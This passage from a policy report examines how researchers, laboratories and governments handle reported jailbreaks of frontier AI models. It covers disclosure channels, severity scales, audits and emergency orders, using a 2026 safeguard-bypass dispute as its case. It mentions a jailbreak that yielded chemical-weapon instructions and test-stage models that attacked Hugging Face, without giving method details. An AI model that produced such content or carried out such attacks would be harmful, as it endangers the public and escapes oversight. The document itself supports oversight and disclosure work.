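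**The laboratory** can do the most with the report, because it can change the classifier and search its records for anyone who has already used the prompts. But it would rather not admit to a serious weakness, and it may not reply. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage laboratories from answering, because a written record of a danger could help someone prove negligence.

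**A government body** can test the prompts on several companies' models and assess their severity independently of the seller, though it can't repair the model. UK AISI says that it and its American counterpart, CAISI, already help OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix weaknesses. Much depends on which officials get the report. In June, news of a bypass reached people who could restrict the model, and they did. An intelligence service might prefer to keep a weakness for its own use. In Germany, a draft reform would require the national cybersecurity agency to pass zero-days to the foreign intelligence service, according to *Policy Pulse*. A researcher who expected that would have less reason to report to the agency.

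**The public** includes attackers, who could use the prompts at once, but also customers who could take precautions and researchers who could check the finding. The option to publish also puts pressure on companies, even if the researcher never uses it. Schneier (2025), in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, repeats his 2007 argument that reporting flaws privately works only as long as companies know that researchers might publish. A permanent confidentiality agreement removes that pressure by ruling out publication.

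The researcher should therefore tell both laboratories first, at the same time, and send a copy to a government testing body such as AISI. Telling only one laboratory would leave the other company's users exposed. The researcher should also set a publication date at the start. Thirty days would have been enough for Anthropic to block Amazon's technique, though a harder problem might justify an extension. After that, the researcher can describe the weakness and report how long each company took to respond, but keep the exact prompts private as long as they work on any model. If attackers are already using the technique, the public needs a warning sooner.

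Reporting flaws can be a lot of work for an unpaid volunteer. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The rules also vary between reporting systems. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 and found that only three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations.

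Their alternative, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form that can produce a report for every affected developer. They consulted 49 experts while designing it. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. The form therefore has six required questions and shows others only when relevant.

FLARE-AI connects to organisations including the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the Center's staff can review a report and arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. When FLARE-AI launched in July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so a researcher might still have had to contact each laboratory separately.

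## Shared standards, independent review and appeal

Even when a report about a broken safeguard reaches every laboratory and agency that needs it, they may disagree about how serious it is. They can still reach consensus by agreeing on a procedure that binds all of them, including those who think its result is wrong. Two neighbours who dispute a boundary can do the same by agreeing to accept a surveyor's line.

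Anthropic calls its severity scale for jailbreaks a draft "consensus framework". The scale would bind both Anthropic and the government only if Anthropic had to act on a high score for its own model and officials had to accept a low one. A binding procedure also needs a decision-maker, a deadline, and a rule about who can overrule the decision. By early December 2026, several American institutions could supply some of these, but none of the institutions described below could bind both a laboratory and the federal government.

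### A severity standard with a neutral owner

Software companies share a scale for rating the severity of security flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It belongs to FIRST, an international association of incident response teams from companies, governments and universities. FIRST writes the scoring rules, and vendors and others apply them. A vendor can't change the rules after a bad score, but it can still understate the severity of its own flaws. A jailbreak scale would therefore need neutral scorers as well as a neutral owner.

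So far it has neither. Anthropic drafted its scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and the Frontier Model Forum's similar scale also comes from the industry. Anthropic has promised to start preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. In June it also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night. Few outside bodies could respond that quickly. But Anthropic confirms the severity itself, and no outsider can overrule it.

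FIRST or a similar association could take over the scale and appoint a panel of researchers, incident responders, laboratory staff and government testers. When a laboratory and an agency disagreed about a jailbreak, three panel members with no stake in that laboratory could score it within, say, three days. A larger group could hear any objection afterwards. The scorers would need access to the model and to competing models, because most of the disagreement in June was about how much the jailbreak added to what other models could do.

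A score does little to resolve a dispute unless both sides have already agreed what action it calls for. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and its draft doesn't supply one. The parties could agree, for example, that the laboratory has two weeks to fix a problem scored medium, and that a critical score justifies suspending the model immediately. Such thresholds are easier to set fairly before anyone knows whose model they will affect.

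### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, which resulted from the June executive order. Steptoe lists its members as the secretaries of the Treasury, defence and homeland security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian systems. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it and that open-source software providers take part.

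Gold Eagle decides which reported flaws are genuine, which reports describe the same flaw, and which flaws need fixing first. If ten companies run similar models over the same open-source program, its maintainer may receive ten reports of one mistake. Gold Eagle's staff are supposed to check and merge such reports and pass the results on through VINCE, a disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. They also try to keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that people who find flaws by traditional means should keep reporting them through VINCE, and victims of an attack should keep using the existing incident channels.

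Nobody outside the government has to join Gold Eagle or follow its priorities. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to install patches, but its orders generally don't apply to private companies. A maintainer who thinks Gold Eagle has ranked a flaw wrongly can ignore the ranking.

It is hard to judge how well the clearinghouse works. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) reported that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers and named no participating companies. Merging reports should save maintainers time, but somebody still has to write the patches. Moussouris alluded to this in the title of her July post on the clearinghouse, "All that Glitters is Not Patched". Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November had no known patch.

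Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warned in June that the order did not specify whether the public could request what companies submit, or whether regulators could use it against them. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but as of early September it was due to expire at the end of that month. Wiley advised participants to seek protection in their contracts in case Congress let the law lapse.

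Gold Eagle might reduce the harm from flaws that models find. It has no say in whether a model should help someone find them.

### Joint testing with CAISI

CAISI's staff test models and safeguards, so they examine the limits themselves. By June 2026 Anthropic had worked with government partners on pre-release testing for nearly two years. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's new classifier before the June controls ended, so joint testing can be quick enough for a dispute of this kind.

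CAISI can only advise. The commerce secretary can disregard its findings, and a laboratory that takes part voluntarily can release a model whatever the testers think. CAISI sells no models, which makes it more independent of the laboratories than an industry body would be, though it relies on them for access and Anthropic has offered it computing capacity. It is much less independent of the Commerce Department, which it is part of. For example, a tester who found in June that the bypass was trivial would have been contradicting the secretary's order.

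The public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic. CAISI could have published it itself, as it did with its July findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Even a two-page statement would have helped if it listed the tasks the testers had tried with Amazon's technique and the other models that could do them.

The department could turn this testing into a binding procedure by promising not to restrict a model on technical grounds without a written opinion from CAISI. If there was no time to get one first, CAISI would have to provide it within a few days. The secretary could still reject the opinion but would have to explain why in public.

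### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories, and he committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator already based at a lab, with an account on its systems, could check a reported jailbreak within hours. They could also see what happens between releases, which visiting testers usually miss. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing, and an evaluator without a deadline might have asked beforehand how well the test environment was isolated.

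The same closeness can make an evaluator less independent. Evaluators who work alongside a laboratory's staff every day may start to think like them, especially if the laboratory pays the evaluators or can end their placement. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and the law lets those examiners demand records, whereas an AI evaluator working by invitation sees only what the laboratory agrees to show.

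The two pledges are therefore only as valuable as their terms. Someone other than the laboratory should choose the evaluators and be able to replace them. The evaluators need access to the model without its safeguards. They also need a sample of the requests that the classifier blocks, so that they can tell whether it is stopping attackers or defenders. Above all, they need permission to tell the government and the public about a serious problem without the laboratory's consent. If they can only advise, the chief executive can overrule them without anyone outside the laboratory knowing.

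### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois has the strictest audit law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit for any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

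The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably needed for the work, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

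Only the attorney general can sue over a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in about $5 million an hour in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum first fine would equal about 12 minutes of revenue. A published report that it had broken its own rules would probably worry it more, now that its shares trade publicly.

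The audit establishes whether a developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follows it, but not whether the plan is good. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of the dispute over cyber models. It requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step would usually fall outside the definition. A false refusal that leaves a hospital exposed would usually fall outside it too.

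Under the definition in the Illinois law, a developer need not count the risk from information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere, but another foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model, doesn't qualify as an alternative source. Anthropic's scale does count other models. The Illinois rule prevents laboratories from discounting a risk because rival models already pose it, at least for information, but it also makes the law less useful for measuring what a limit on one model would prevent.

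California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires laboratories to hire one. The signed text of the first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. In a lawsuit over harm, a passed audit would be relevant but would not decide the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one earlier version would have created a state commission on AI safety, and another would have let courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Without that presumption, laboratories have less reason to volunteer for an assessment.

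The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws must be on a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Their reports must describe what they did not assess and any gaps in the evidence. This disclosure would be useful in a cyber audit, because a clean result means little if the auditor never saw the model with its safeguards off.

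According to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce said an earlier draft was premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. The final law partly reflects this objection, since it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones are available. SB 813's working groups are supposed to help identify those standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law doesn't mention security researchers.

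### A fair emergency order

Voluntary testing and yearly audits don't restrain an official who wants to suspend a model tonight. A law or regulation could do that without taking away the power to act, if it required six things:

1. Officials notify the laboratory before the order takes effect and give it a chance to answer, even if only for a few hours.
2. The order gives written reasons. It identifies the capability that worries officials and explains why a narrower measure would not be enough.
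3. Defenders whom the government has already approved keep their access.
4. Technical reviewers who had no part in the decision test the claim within a few days.
5. The order expires after two weeks unless officials renew it with up-to-date evidence.
6. The laboratory and customers who lost access can appeal to someone outside the department that issued the order.

Some of these protections already exist in less urgent settings. Before California removes an auditor from its register, AB 1405 requires written notice of the reasons and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal, which would give the auditor a clearer right of reply than Anthropic had in June.

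Officials can reply that a real emergency leaves no time for any of this. A foreign intelligence service might be building exploits with a jailbroken model while lawyers exchange letters. If news of a coming order leaked, attackers would hurry to finish. The evidence might come from a spy or an intercepted message, and a written explanation could reveal the source.

The danger of delay is a good reason to postpone some of the steps, but not to drop them. Officials can write an expiry date and a list of exempt defenders into an order in minutes. The full reasons, the technical review and the appeal can follow while the model is offline. Similarly, an American federal judge can issue an urgent temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but must explain why, and the order normally lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The other side can ask for an early hearing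 to have it lifted.

Secret evidence is harder to handle, because a laboratory can't answer an accusation it isn't allowed to see. Reviewers with security clearances could examine the evidence, but they may not know how the laboratory would have responded. Officials could at least follow the Illinois rule for audit reports, under which a developer that removes sensitive passages must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full report until five years after it withdraws the model. In June, secrecy might have protected intelligence about Chinese access to Mythos, but it could not have kept the bypass from Anthropic, because Amazon had told the company about it first.

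The Commerce Department could adopt most of the six steps by regulation, but a meaningful appeal would probably need an act of Congress. Under the Export Administration Regulations, appeals generally go to the under-secretary whose bureau administers the controls. In June, that official, Jeffrey Kessler, would have been reviewing an order signed by his own superior. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts such decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court, which leaves narrower claims, such as that an order was unconstitutional or that the department had no power to issue it.

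### How the institutions compare

The entries below are judgements based on the rules and promises as they stood in early December 2026. The severity panel and the emergency order are proposals.

| Institution | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Accountability | Researchers' voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral severity panel | Days | High, if it can use the models | High | Published rules and a second hearing | Strong, as panel members |
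| Gold Eagle | Unknown | High on software flaws | Low, since senior officials run it | Through the president and Congress | Some, through open-source providers |
| CAISI testing | Days to weeks | High | Fair from laboratories, low from the Commerce Department | Weak when it doesn't publish its findings | No guaranteed role |
| Embedded evaluators | Hours | High, with full access | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Weak without a right to speak publicly | Depends on who is chosen |
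| Illinois audits | Yearly, from 2028 | The auditor must prove competence | Fair, though the developer picks the auditor | Published reports and small fines | No guaranteed role |
| California auditors | Criteria by 2028, register by 2029 | Depends on the criteria | Fair | A public register and a way to report misconduct | Possible, through working groups |
| Emergency order with six steps | Hours to issue, days to review | Depends on the reviewers | High, if the appeal leaves the department | High | Good, as reviewers and as customers who can appeal |

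Evaluators embedded in a laboratory would be the fastest reviewers, but they are also the easiest for the laboratory to influence. Auditors have clearer rules on independence but would arrive months after a dispute like the one in June. A laboratory and the government could combine the two approaches by having embedded evaluators collect the evidence and an outside panel judge it.

### June 2026 under different rules

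Nobody can rerun the Fable 5 dispute, so what each institution would have changed is a matter of reasoning and not evidence.

An Illinois audit would have changed the least. The auditor might have confirmed that Anthropic followed its own plan when it released the model on 9 June, but nobody would have asked for a new audit two days later. A Californian audit would have had the same limitation, and it would have been voluntary.

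Joint testing could have prevented the argument over whether the government had cleared the release. If CAISI had given Anthropic a signed note before 9 June, stating what it had tested and whether anyone objected, neither side could later have given its own version. A second note on 12 June would have recorded whether the department's testers thought the bypass was dangerous. If they thought it was not, Lutnick might still have issued the directive, but he would have been acting against written advice.

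Embedded evaluators could have helped on Thursday 11 June, or earlier if Amazon had already reported the bypass to Anthropic. Officials most needed to know whether Amazon's technique unlocked anything worse than its report showed. With Mythos 5 available for comparison, the evaluators could have tried the technique on harder targets than the simple ones in the report. A few hours of testing couldn't have ruled that out, and officials would have believed the result only if they trusted the evaluators more than they trusted Anthropic.

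On Friday, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether the bypass justified withdrawing the model. With a severity panel and a rule that both had accepted, they could have sent Amazon's report to the panel and argued about the evidence. The panel would probably have needed the weekend, so officials who feared an attack that night would still have wanted a temporary order.

Gold Eagle would have had almost nothing to do. By Moussouris's account, Amazon's report contained no new flaws, so there was nothing to patch.

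Under the six steps, Lutnick's letter would have had to explain what the bypass made possible. The administration could have let the Glasswing partners it had already approved keep Mythos 5 while it looked into those Anthropic had added. Those defenders would have gained up to two weeks of access, since Lutnick did not restore the model to trusted partners until 26 June. A two-week order would have expired that day, and he would have had to renew it and give reasons to keep Fable 5 offline until the end of the month. By 26 June, a reviewer could have had the results of Anthropic's tests on other models, and perhaps CAISI's.

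None of these procedures would have repaired the distrust over the South Korean company, because testing a model cannot settle a dispute about a customer's ties to China. To settle it, officials would have had to show their intelligence to someone with a security clearance whom Anthropic also trusted, and the two sides had not agreed on anyone.
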